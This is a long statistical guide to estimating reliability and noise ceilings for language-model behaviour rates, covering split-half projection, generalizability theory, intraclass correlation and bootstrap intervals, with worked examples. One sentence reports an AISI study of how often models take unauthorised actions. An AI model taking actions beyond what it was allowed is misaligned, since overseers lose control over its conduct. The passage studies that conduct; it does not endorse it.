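A single response is either 0 or 1, so the rank correlation between single responses equals their Pearson correlation. Projecting from single responses therefore gives the Pearson reliability of 0.56, and a ceiling of 0.75 when the correct value is 0.71. Projecting from halves of five responses gives a ceiling only 0.01 too high. When the rates are normally distributed, projecting from halves gives a correlation of 0.540, almost the same as the actual 0.538.

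*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) uses this projection to study which mathematics problems a model learns to solve in *post-training*, the training that follows its initial training on large amounts of text. The units are competition problems that the base model rarely solves. Duan collected eight post-trained versions of one small base model and ten of another, mostly released by different groups. Duan then measured how much each version's pass rate on each problem had risen. The target is each problem's average gain across versions, so each version serves as a replicate.

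Duan computed the Spearman correlation between the two halves' average gains for every way of dividing the versions in half, then averaged these correlations and projected the average to the full set. The square root of the projected value was about 0.9 for both base models. Pearson correlations gave 0.89 and 0.92, so applying the limit to rank correlations probably introduces little error here. Such an error would also matter little for the main comparison, because the best single signal available before training, the pass rate of a larger model, correlated with the gains at only 0.52 and 0.45.

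There is less reason to trust the projection when a study has many zeros. Researchers can avoid it by running two full-size measurements and correlating the ranks directly. Alternatively, they can fit a distribution to the true rates and simulate pairs of full-size measurements. The simulation also gives the score a perfect predictor would get.

### What statisticians have proved about noisy ranks

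The limit √R_S applies to a predictor's correlation with the *measured* rates. Researchers often also want the predictor's correlation with the true rates. For Pearson correlation, they can get this by dividing the correlation with the measured rates by √R, but no such rule holds in general for Spearman correlation.

When many rates are very small, a predictor's rank correlation with the measured rates can exceed its rank correlation with the true rates. Suppose half the prompts have different true rates below one in a million, the other half have rates spread between 0.2 and 0.9, and each prompt gets 10,000 responses. A predictor orders the upper half perfectly and places the lower half beneath it in random order. Its Spearman correlation is 0.88 with the true rates but 0.94 with the measured rates, because nearly all the prompts it misordered are tied at a measured rate of zero. R_S is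 almost 1 here, so dividing by √R_S leaves the score at 0.94.

Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, note that statisticians had done surprisingly little work on this question, although economists often choose rank correlations because their data are noisy. They assume continuous variables with additive errors that are independent of the true values. For Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, they prove that noise shrinks a positive correlation towards zero if two conditions hold. Higher values of one true variable must go with higher values of the other throughout the range, and the differences between pairs must have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. They found no comparably simple conditions for Spearman correlation.

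Kitagawa and colleagues give an approximate correction for both coefficients, which works best when the errors are small. They tested it on simulated normal data with a true Spearman correlation of about 0.48. When the error variance was half the true variance in both variables, the uncorrected estimate was about a third too low, and the correction removed roughly 55% of that bias. With much smaller errors, it removed more than 70%. Users have to supply the error variances, which were treated as known in the simulations.

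Behaviour rates fit these assumptions poorly, because their sampling error depends on the true rate and counts produce ties. However, the correction allows measurements to be an increasing transformation of a quantity with constant error. Rates roughly meet this condition when counts are not too close to zero or their maximum, because the arcsine of the square root of a rate then has roughly constant sampling error. The correction is therefore plausible for common behaviours but not for rare ones.

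A second approach relies on the normal distribution. Rosner and Glynn (2017), as described by Tu, Li and Shepherd, estimate a Pearson correlation for clustered data by maximum likelihood and convert it to a Spearman correlation with the normal-distribution formula. This works well when the normal model fits, but it has the same weakness as that formula when half the prompts have a measured value of zero.

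Evidence from incomes suggests that ranking reduces the effect of noise without removing it. Nybom and Stuhler (2015), in *Biases in standard measures of intergenerational income dependence*, found considerably weaker attenuation in rank-based measures when comparing Swedish parents' and children's incomes. The remaining effect can be large. In *Distributional Effects with Two-Sided Measurement Error* (2021), allowing for measurement error raised the rank correlation between parents' and children's incomes from 0.209 to 0.353.

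### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of units that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The square-root limit also holds for tau, by the same proof applied to pairs of units, but it is much looser. When the scores are jointly normal, tau is (2/π) · arcsin(r), where r is the Pearson correlation. At R = 0.64, two measurements have a tau of 0.44 with each other, so the limit is the square root of 0.44, or 0.66, but a perfect predictor reaches only 0.59.

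The gap arises because a noiseless predictor always puts a given pair of prompts in the same order, while the measured rates of two prompts with nearly equal true rates fall in either order about equally often. The predictor would reach the limit only if every pair had the same chance of being measured in the right order. For tau, computing the perfect predictor's score directly, by formula or simulation, is therefore better than taking a square root. Many zeros in the data also narrow tau's range, and *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (2022) derives the bounds for that case.

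## Separating noise from contexts and noise from seeds

In the running example so far, every response has had its own context and seed, so one error variance could cover both. Many studies instead use a few contexts per unit and sample several responses in each. The study of moral judgment described at the start presents each scenario in six versions and collects ten responses per version. Those sixty responses give less information about a scenario than sixty responses in sixty versions would, because the ten responses to one version share that version's peculiarities.

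### Reliability with several responses per context

Suppose a study draws m contexts independently for each unit, and the model responds k times in each. The reliability of the measured rates is then

R = V_unit / (V_unit + V_context/m + V_sample/(mk)).

V_unit is the variance of the true rates across units. V_context is the variance of a unit's rate from one context to another, and averaging over m contexts divides it by m. V_sample is the variance of single responses within one context, and averaging divides it by the total number of responses, mk. The table applies the formula to the running example, with 50 responses per prompt in every row.

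| Contexts × samples | V_context/m | V_sample/(mk) | Reliability R | Ceiling √R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0012 | 0.321 | 0.566 |
| 5 × 10 | 0.0040 | 0.0012 | 0.658 | 0.811 |
| 10 × 5 | 0.0020 | 0.0012 | 0.758 | 0.870 |
| 50 × 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.862 | 0.928 |

The sampling term is the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the number of contexts. More samples per context cannot make up for too few contexts. With ten contexts and unlimited sampling, R would still be only 0.833 and the ceiling 0.913.

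This way of dividing up the error is called *generalizability theory*. It extends classical test theory by giving each source of error its own variance. A researcher first estimates these variances from data (a G-study), then uses them to calculate the reliability of designs not yet run (a D-study).

### Estimating the variances from data

Analysis of variance estimates the three variances from three *mean squares*. Each mean square measures how much the data vary at one level, scaled to the variance of a single response.

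| Mean square | Calculation | Expected value | Running example, 10 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS_sample | variance of the k responses in a context, averaged over all contexts | V_sample | 0.060 |
| MS_context | k times the variance of a unit's m context averages, averaged over units | V_sample + k·V_context | 0.160 |
| MS_unit | mk times the variance of the measured rates across units | V_sample + k·V_context + mk·V_unit | 0.660 |

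The variances are V_context = (0.160 − 0.060)/5 = 0.020 and V_unit = (0.660 − 0.160)/50 = 0.010. In real data the mean squares vary by chance, so the estimate of a variance near zero can be negative. For the design a study used, R is 1 − MS_context/MS_unit, which is 0.758 here.

Skipping the subtraction leads to large errors. The measured rates in this design have a variance of 0.0132, about a third more than the variance of the true rates, and testing more prompts does not remove the excess. Wang used five answers per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to estimate how much the difference in accuracy between two models varies from problem to problem. Without the correction, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems.

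Researchers who collect one response per context cannot calculate MS_sample. They can still estimate R for their own design, because MS_context then contains both kinds of noise. But they cannot tell how much of that noise comes from contexts, so they cannot predict the R of another design. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem for benchmarks where each model answers each question once, because nobody can then distinguish a model's unusual strength on one question from a lucky answer. A small pilot with two or more responses per context solves this problem.

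### How to divide a fixed number of responses

With n = mk responses per unit, the error variance is

(k·V_context + V_sample)/n.

For a fixed n, this is smallest when k is 1, so every response should have a new context. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) similarly finds that an average over prompts has the smallest variance when it uses as many prompts as possible, with one response to each. This result assumes that adding prompts requires no extra resources.

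Contexts can be expensive, for example when each is a long conversation that someone has to write or simulate. If a new context costs c times as much as one response, the best number of samples per context is about

k = √(c · V_sample/V_context).

In the running example, V_sample is three times V_context. If a context uses as much of the budget as three responses, the best k is 3. A budget equivalent to 60 responses then covers ten contexts with three samples each, which gives an R of 0.71. With one sample per context, the same budget would cover 15 contexts, but R would be only 0.65.

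Extra samples from the same context quickly stop helping when contexts differ a lot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of a mathematics problem from one template. Results on problems from the same template correlated at 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard deviation of a model's average score by only about 2%. Doubling the number of independent problems would have lowered it by 29%.

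*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to divide a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Making each call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error in the average accuracy as an allocation based on estimated variances. Much of the variance-based allocation's advantage came from adding questions, which does not raise the ceiling on how well a predictor can do.

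### A retest needs fresh contexts

Suppose a researcher repeats the 10 × 5 design with the same ten contexts for each prompt and new seeds. A prompt that happened to get contexts that raise its rate will measure high both times. The covariance between the two measurements is then

V_unit + V_context/m = 0.010 + 0.002 = 0.012.

Dividing by the variance of the measured rates, 0.0132, gives a correlation of 0.909. With fresh contexts, the expected correlation is 0.758. The square root of 0.909 gives a ceiling of 0.953, which is well above the correct 0.870 because the calculation treats chance variation from the sampled contexts as a real difference between prompts.

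| Contexts × samples | Correct ceiling | Retest correlation with the same contexts | False ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 0.566 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| 5 × 10 | 0.811 | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| 10 × 5 | 0.870 | 0.909 | 0.953 |
| 50 × 1 | 0.928 | 0.897 | 0.947 |

A single context with 50 samples has the highest false ceiling and the lowest correct one, so a lab that chose its design by rerunning it with the same contexts would choose the worst of the four. The false ceiling also makes predictors look weaker than they are. A predictor that scores 0.80 against the 10 × 5 measurements has a correlation of 0.92 with the true rates, but dividing by the false ceiling of 0.953 would give only 0.84. Reusing even half of the contexts raises the retest correlation from 0.758 to 0.833.

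Psychologists have separate names for the two kinds of repetition. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes test-retest consistency, which concerns repeated administrations, from *parallel-forms* equivalence, which concerns prompts with the same meaning. Estimating a ceiling for behaviour rates requires both parallel forms and new seeds.

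*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the difference with simulated data in which three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English. Each model grades every request five times with each of four wordings of the grading instructions. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93. When differences between wordings and between models were counted as error, the reliability of a single grade fell to 0.74. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, but four grades from two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the example shows how the error arises but not how large it usually is.

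In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) describe a real case where reruns are useless for this purpose. They tested 15 small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and took the most probable option as each model's answer. Running the same prompt again gives identical answers, so the retest correlation is 1. They also presented every question in 32 configurations, varying the instruction wording, the option order and the number of solved examples. When they treated configuration as noise, no model's results under a single configuration had a reliability above 0.65. A predictor of which questions a model gets right could therefore reach a correlation of at most about 0.81 with those results. On three other benchmarks, wherever a single configuration had a reliability of at least 0.2, averaging over all 32 raised it to at least 0.91.

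New contexts also have to differ from each other as much as contexts in the stated distribution do. Ten light edits of one sentence, for example, are closer to one context than to ten. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases hide the error caused by wording, while paraphrases that change the grading criteria exaggerate it.

### When all units share one set of contexts

Some contexts can go with any unit, such as a system prompt, an answer format or a block of irrelevant text. A study can then draw one set of m contexts and present every unit in all of them. This makes part of the context noise harmless. V_context splits into V_shift, from contexts that raise or lower the rate equally on every unit, and V_interaction, from contexts that affect some units more than others. A common shift adds the same amount to every measured rate, so it changes neither the ranking nor the Pearson correlation.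 That leaves

R = V_unit / (V_unit + V_interaction/m + V_sample/(mk)).

If 0.008 of the context variance in the running example were a common shift, the 10 × 5 design with shared contexts would have an R of 0.806 and a ceiling of 0.898, compared with 0.758 and 0.870 with separate contexts. A retest still needs a new set of contexts, because the interactions would otherwise repeat.

The shift still affects the level of the rates. With ten shared contexts, the average rate over all prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 around its true value of 0.10, however many prompts the study included. Kishore therefore separates two measures of reliability. The *generalizability coefficient* excludes common shifts and suits rankings and correlations, while the *dependability coefficient* counts them as error and suits claims about absolute levels, such as whether a predictor's rates are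 the right size.

A handful of shared contexts gives a poor estimate of the variance of the common shift. With four wordings, Kishore's 95% confidence interval for this variance ran from 0.016 to 0.996. The interval for the interaction between wordings and requests was only 0.041 to 0.068, because all 120 requests contributed to it. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

On a scale from 0 to 1, few contexts shift every unit by the same amount. A context that doubles every rate adds more to high rates than to low ones, so the analysis counts part of its effect as an interaction even though the units stay in the same order. The formula then makes the ceiling slightly too low. Correlating two measurements, each with its own set of contexts shared by all units, avoids the problem.

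Interactions between context and question can be large even when average accuracy barely changes. When Zhang and colleagues put nonsense words in front of benchmark questions, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks, but its accuracy on single questions changed by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points, after subtracting the change expected from sampling noise alone. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3 points on average on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but its accuracy on single questions changed by an average of 11 points and fell by 53 points on the worst-affected tenth. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a context changes the ranking of questions.

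### Which differences count as noise

Whether a difference between contexts is noise depends on the question a study is meant to answer. Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding this before seeing the results. A factor is a *replicate* if the reported result does not specify its level and its levels are interchangeable. The study averages over replicates and treats their variation as noise. A factor is a *protocol* if the result specifies its level. For example, "zero-shot accuracy" specifies that the questions were asked without solved examples. Each protocol defines its own target, so it needs its own measured rates and ceiling. In generalizability theory, replicates are *random facets* and protocols are *fixed facets*.

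Li and Ni compared two small models from 2024 on ARC-Easy, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points. With two solved examples before each question, Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points. Each figure is an average over the same 16 combinations of wording and option order, and neither gap is due to chance. Averaging over both settings would hide the reversal and show only a 6.4-point lead for Qwen2-1.5B. In 270 comparisons between models on four benchmarks, the leader changed between settings 16 times, and in 15 of those cases the combined average still gave one apparent winner.

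Changing the wording was much more like repeating the same test. On ARC-Easy, 93 pairs of models had the same clear winner with and without examples, and only one of those results reversed when Li and Ni tried four new wordings. Model rankings were therefore much more stable than results on single questions.

The rule still requires judgement about which levels can stand in for each other. Llama-3.2-3B did badly with two examples largely because of how Li and Ni inserted them. Its accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89 when the same examples appeared as earlier chat turns instead of as text before the question. The two formats are not interchangeable for this model, even though the label "two-shot accuracy" covers both.

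Li and Ni advise treating a factor as a protocol when in doubt, because combining settings that disagree can produce a result that is true of neither. Keeping settings separate loses some statistical power if they agree. In their simulations with stable rankings, separate comparisons gave the right verdict for 89.5% of pairs, and combined comparisons gave a winner for nearly all pairs.

The same choice determines whether 0.953 is a false ceiling in the running example. If a study is only about behaviour in its ten chosen contexts, 0.953 is the correct limit for a predictor that is given those contexts. The limit remains 0.870 for a predictor given only the prompt, because it has no information about which contexts happened to raise the prompt's rate. In Kishore's example, with four wordings and three models, reliability similarly rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the three models are the only graders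 of interest, but the result then gives no information about other models.

A predictor's score can describe either the prompts in the test set or all prompts of that kind. The second claim is more uncertain because the score also depends on which prompts were chosen. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* on one fixed set of questions from *generalized accuracy* across the wider population of similar questions.

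### How large the two kinds of noise are

Wang measured noise on many benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong. *Prediction noise* is the variance between repeated answers to one question. *Data noise* is the variance between questions, which is the signal for a predictor. Wang found that a model's accuracies on single questions roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. In that distribution, exactly half the variance of a single answer comes from differences between questions. One answer per question would therefore give an R of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.71, and five answers would raise R to 0.83 and the ceiling to 0.91.

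The running example is much noisier, with only a ninth of its variance lying between units. Benchmarks are less noisy partly because their questions tend to be either easy or hard for a given model. They also normally present each question in only one wording, so the variance between questions includes luck with the wording. This means 0.71 and 0.91 are ceilings for predicting results in that wording, and the ceilings for predicting results across wordings would be lower.

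Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, changes how much of the noise comes from seeds and how much from contexts. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about short programs. Prediction noise was the larger part of the variation in the models' differences at a temperature of 0.8, and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total stayed about the same. A low temperature makes reruns agree more closely without reducing the noise from contexts. It can also change the behaviour rate itself, so temperature is usually better treated as a protocol.

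Predicting the questions on which one model will beat another is much harder than predicting one model's results. On MATH500, the standard error of such differences from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. With one answer from each model, this corresponds to an R below 0.20 and a ceiling below 0.45. For two training runs that started from the same model, the ratio on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified was about one sixth, which corresponds to an R of 0.03 and a ceiling of 0.16. Raising that ceiling to 0.71 would take 36 answers per task from each model. All of Wang's data concern correctness, so the ratios may differ for behaviours such as flattery or deception.

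The shares of noise from contexts and from seeds can differ even between two measures of the same output. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) scored models' ideas for originality and fluency. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality but 34% of the variance in fluency. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, although the prompts differed in strategy, not just wording.

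Evidence on prompt wording in safety and alignment evaluations is mixed, partly because studies vary different things. Messing analysed AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which other language models judge whether a response is harmful, by keeping the responses fixed and varying the instructions to the judges. The wording of those instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score, while the choice of judge accounted for 43.8%. This result does not show how prompt wording affects the behaviour under test. The percentages also describe the benchmark's average, in which noise on single items has largely cancelled out. Messing notes that rerun noise is large for single items, which a predictor has to rank.

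Studies that change what the tested model reads find larger effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), whom Lin cites, found that moral judgments changed dramatically after trivial edits such as replacing "Case 1" with "(A)". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied when models take unauthorised actions. Clarifying or modifying the instructions affected how often they did so about as much as strategic factors, such as a stronger incentive.

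Only some of that variation is noise. Changing "Case 1" to "(A)" leaves the question the same, so the two versions are replicates. A clarification that tells the model what it may do changes the situation, so results with and without it need separate ceilings. Neither study reports how much of the variation is specific to individual scenarios. When all scenarios share the same contexts, only that part lowers the ceiling.

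## Estimating reliability by repeating or splitting the measurement

The running example gives its variances, but a real study has to estimate R from its own responses. Researchers do this by running the whole measurement twice, by splitting one measurement into halves, or by comparing the variation within units with the variation between them. Each method needs at least two independent replicates per unit. The target determines what each replicate has to redraw, as the previous section explained. In the examples here, a replicate is one response with a new context and a new seed unless otherwise stated.

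### Two full runs

The inputs are a set of units and enough budget to measure each of them twice. The output is R for one run.

1. Draw contexts and seeds for every unit, collect the responses and calculate the measured rates.
2. Repeat this with new contexts and new seeds, but with the same model, settings and number of responses.
3. Correlate the two columns of rates across units. The result estimates R, and its square root is the ceiling for a predictor's correlation with either run.

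Repeating the measurement makes the fewest assumptions, and it works for rank correlations without any projection. It takes twice as many responses, but the second run is useful because the average of both runs is a better target than either alone. In the running example, averaging two runs of ten responses raises R from 0.56 to 0.71 and the ceiling from 0.75 to 0.85.

The estimate fails if something other than chance changes between the runs. For example, a provider may update the model, which lowers the correlation. The estimate also fails if the runs share noise. Software that stores responses and reuses them would push the correlation to 1.

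*SCRIBE* includes a check for such changes. In two separate rounds of data collection, its participants rated how strongly various properties apply to words. For words without a surrounding sentence, the average ratings from the two rounds correlated at 0.81. After correction for the noise within each round, the correlation was 1.02, which is equal to 1 within estimation error, so both rounds ranked the items by the same underlying values. Ratings were slightly lower overall in the second round, which does not affect the correlation.

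### Random halves and the Spearman–Brown formula

A study with only one measurement can split it in half to estimate R for the full measurement. This requires an even number of independent replicates per unit.

1. For each unit, divide the replicates at random into two equal halves, keeping all responses from one context in the same half.
2. Average each half and correlate the two columns of averages across units.
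3. Repeat this for many random divisions and average the correlations to get r.
4. Project r to the full size with R = 2r/(1 + r), and take the square root to get the ceiling.

The projection is necessary because each half contains only half of the responses and is therefore noisier than the full measurement. To derive it, let V be the variance of the true rates and E the error variance of one small measurement, so that r = V/(V + E). Averaging k such measurements with independent errors leaves V unchanged and reduces the error variance to E/k. The reliability of the average is

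R_k = V / (V + E/k) = kV / (kV + E).

Dividing the top and bottom by V + E turns V into r and E into 1 − r, which gives

R_k = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Setting k to 2 gives the version in step 4.

If the halves correlate at 0.60, signal makes up 0.60 of the variance of each half and noise 0.40. The full measurement has the same signal but half the noise, so R is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75, and the ceiling is 0.87.

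The formula also gives the number of responses a study needs. A single response in the running example has a reliability of 0.11, so reaching a ceiling of 0.90 (R = 0.81) takes about 34 responses per prompt.

The way a study splits its data can bias the reliability estimate. *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues, 2021) describes psychological tests that alternate between two types of trial, so that splitting odd from even trials puts each type in its own half. The study of moral judgment presents every question template with the two actions in both orders. If its data file alternates the orders, an odd–even split would have the same problem, comparing one order with the other.

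Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, tested several methods on simulated reaction times. The average over many random splits predicted the correlation with a second measurement better than a single odd–even split. About 5,400 splits were enough in every condition they tried, and larger samples of people needed fewer. They also found it best to average the correlations before applying the formula. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* instead calculates a ceiling for each split and then averages the ceilings, which fails when a split gives a negative correlation.

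Kahveci and colleagues got their most accurate results by putting equal numbers of trials with each stimulus into both halves. This suits a retest that uses the same stimuli. But when contexts are noise, balancing them would put every context into both halves and make the ceiling too high. Balancing is appropriate only for factors that the target holds fixed, such as the order of the actions in the moral judgment study.

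Kahveci and colleagues found that drawing two full-size samples from the data with replacement strongly overestimates reliability, because the same trial can appear in both samples. In the running example with ten responses per prompt, this method would give an expected correlation of 0.71 when R is 0.56. Pronk and colleagues had recommended the method, which seems to avoid the need for a projection.

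### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in single replicates that comes from differences between units. Calculated from the same number of replicates, k, for every unit, it gives the reliability of one replicate or of the average of all k.

1. Calculate the variance of the replicates within each unit and average it over units. This is MS_within.
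2. Calculate the variance of the measured rates across units and multiply it by k. This is MS_unit.
3. For the average of k replicates, R = 1 − MS_within/MS_unit. For one replicate, ICC = (MS_unit − MS_within) / [MS_unit + (k − 1) · MS_within].

With ten responses per prompt in the running example, MS_within is 0.08 and MS_unit is 0.18. This gives an R of 0.56 for the ten-response average and an ICC of 0.11 for a single response, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other. If a study collects several samples per context, each context's average counts as one replicate.

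The ICC uses all the data at once and needs no random splits. In *SCRIBE*, MS_unit was 6.39 times MS_within for words without a sentence, so the average of eight ratings had a reliability R of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92. Split halves gave a ceiling within 0.005 of that.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools. For GPT-4o with web search on the easiest level, their single-run ICC fell from 0.648 with two runs per question to 0.561 with 64. They conclude that the ICC needs 8 to 16 runs per question to stabilise on such tasks. But they did not subtract run-to-run noise from the variance between questions, and this omission alone would give an ICC of about 0.64 with two runs if the true ICC were 0.56. With the subtraction, two runs would give about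 the right ICC on average, though less precisely than more runs would. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares agent configurations, makes this correction.

The formulas also treat shifts common to all units as noise. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes a *consistency* version of the ICC that excludes these shifts. This version is the better choice when all units are measured in the same set of contexts.

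### Matching the ceiling to the score

R must be the reliability of the same measurement used to score the predictor. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares language model predictions with a human survey. For differences between ideological groups, two random halves of the human sample had an average rank correlation of 0.35 across 21 questions, while one model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. The ceiling against a half-sample is about √0.35, or 0.59, so the model reached roughly 79% of it. Using the full-sample ceiling of 0.72 instead would understate this as 65%.

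Unequal numbers of replicates cause a similar problem. Items in *SCRIBE* had between 8 and 20 ratings, so the study repeatedly drew eight ratings per item and computed both the ceiling and the model's score from them. The table gives an example in which a predictor scores 0.65 against the full measurement, whose halves correlate at 0.60.

| Calculation | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|
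| Project once and take the square root (correct) | 0.87 | 75% |
| Take the square root without projecting | 0.77 | 84% |
| Project twice and take the square root | 0.93 | 70% |
| Project once without taking the square root | 0.75 | 87% |

Researchers can easily project twice by accident, because statistical software often returns the reliability of the average, which needs no further projection. They make the same error if they correlate two full runs, apply the formula, and then score the predictor against only one run.

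Splitting samples within contexts is harder to notice because every step of the calculation looks normal. Suppose each prompt in the running example has ten contexts with two responses each.

| Contents of each half | Correlation between halves | Projected R | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from five contexts (correct) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Ten responses at random, ignoring contexts | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
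| One response from each of the ten contexts | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

### Testing whether noise hides agreement between models

Zhang and colleagues used split halves to check their finding that nonsense text affects different questions in different models. They tested eight models on 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very difficult questions), and on 190 questions from GPQA. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten nonsense texts.

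Each question's change in accuracy contains the noise of both averages. To estimate its reliability, Zhang and colleagues divided both sets of answers into random halves, calculated one change from each pair of halves, and correlated the two sets of changes across questions. They averaged the correlations over 200 random divisions. The last two columns below are approximate because the Spearman–Brown formula and the square root were applied to these average correlations.

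| Benchmark | Average split-half correlation | Range across models | Projected R | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPQA | 0.62 | 0.22 to 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| SimpleQA | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| HLE | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Each model's changes largely repeat when the same model answers again, but the average correlation between different models was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise can't explain the lack of agreement on MMLU-Pro. The least reliable model there has a reliability (R) of 0.75, so by the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.30 between any two models would still appear as at least 0.22.

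The same measure does detect agreement when it exists. GPT-5.4's changes on MMLU-Pro under four kinds of irrelevant text, including random webpages and earlier questions and answers, had an average correlation between them of 0.37. If all four comparisons used the same set of answers given without added text, the shared noise would account for only about 0.08 of the 0.37.

The argument is weaker for some pairs of models on GPQA. For example, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had split-half correlations of only 0.22 and 0.32, so a true correlation of 0.30 between them would appear as about 0.13. With 190 questions, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so 0.13 is hard to tell apart from zero.

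Zhang and colleagues split answers at random, so the same nonsense text could appear in both halves. This suits their comparison, because all the models received the same ten texts. But the ceilings in the table are probably too high for a predictor of how answers to a question change with new nonsense texts.

They also split the answers in half to avoid exaggerating the worst effects. If the same answers are used both to find the questions that suffered most and to measure how much they suffered, chance errors that put a question in the worst group also inflate its measured fall. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 20.6 points when they used the same answers for both steps, but by 12.0 points when they used one half to select the questions and the other half to measure the fall.

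### How uncertain the estimate is

An estimate of R depends on which units happen to be in the study, so it can be far off when there are few of them. In simulations, Kahveci and colleagues used each dataset's split-half reliability to predict its correlation with a second dataset from the same simulated people. The table gives the average error of these predictions, which includes chance variation in the second dataset.

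| Number of people | Predicted correlation 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 120 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 240 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | – |

The 21 survey questions mentioned above are an extreme case. A single correlation of 0.35 across 21 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.68, so it gives a very imprecise estimate of the ceiling.

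If true values and errors are normally distributed, the ICC has an exact interval. Let F be MS_unit/MS_within, so that R = 1 − 1/F. The limits are

1 − q_high/F and 1 − q_low/F,

where q_high and q_low are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the F-distribution with n − 1 and n(k − 1) degrees of freedom, for n units. Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, compared eight ways to calculate such intervals. With two measurements per participant and an ICC of at least 0.7, this one contained the true value about 95% of the time with as few as 20 participants. The most widely used method, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, missed that target even with 100.

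For an estimated R of 0.56 from 100 prompts with ten responses each, the exact interval is 0.41 to 0.67, which corresponds to ceilings from 0.64 to 0.82. With the beta distribution from the section on rank correlation, where a few prompts with high rates strongly influence the estimate, the interval should be about 0.35 to 0.70. With 1,000 prompts, it would narrow to about 0.50 to 0.61.

A *bootstrap* over units avoids the normal assumption.

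1. From the n units, draw n with replacement, and take all of a unit's responses whenever it comes up.
2. Recalculate R from this sample with the full procedure, including any splitting and projection.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for R, and the square roots of its ends give the interval for the ceiling.

If several units come from one template, the first step should draw whole templates, because units that share a template are not independent. Zhang and colleagues bootstrapped over questions 1,000 times. On GPQA, the interval for gpt-oss-120b's split-half correlation ran from 0.09 to 0.35, which corresponds to a ceiling between 0.41 and 0.72.

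Every random split uses the same units, so the spread of results across splits does not include the uncertainty from choosing different people or prompts. Even when the same people took part in both measurements, Kahveci and colleagues found that intervals based on this spread missed the correlation with the second measurement 6.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### R depends on which units are in the set

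Liljequist and colleagues describe the ICC as a property of a measurement method applied to a particular population. The same method can have a high R on one set of units and a low R on another, because R depends on how large the noise is relative to the differences between units.

On GAIA, GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.561 on the easiest level and 0.304 on the hardest. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the low value to randomness in the agent's behaviour. But their figures imply that the variance between runs on the same question was smaller on the hardest level, at about 0.044 compared with 0.078 on the easiest. The ICC fell because the agent failed almost every hard question, so its scores varied little from question to question.

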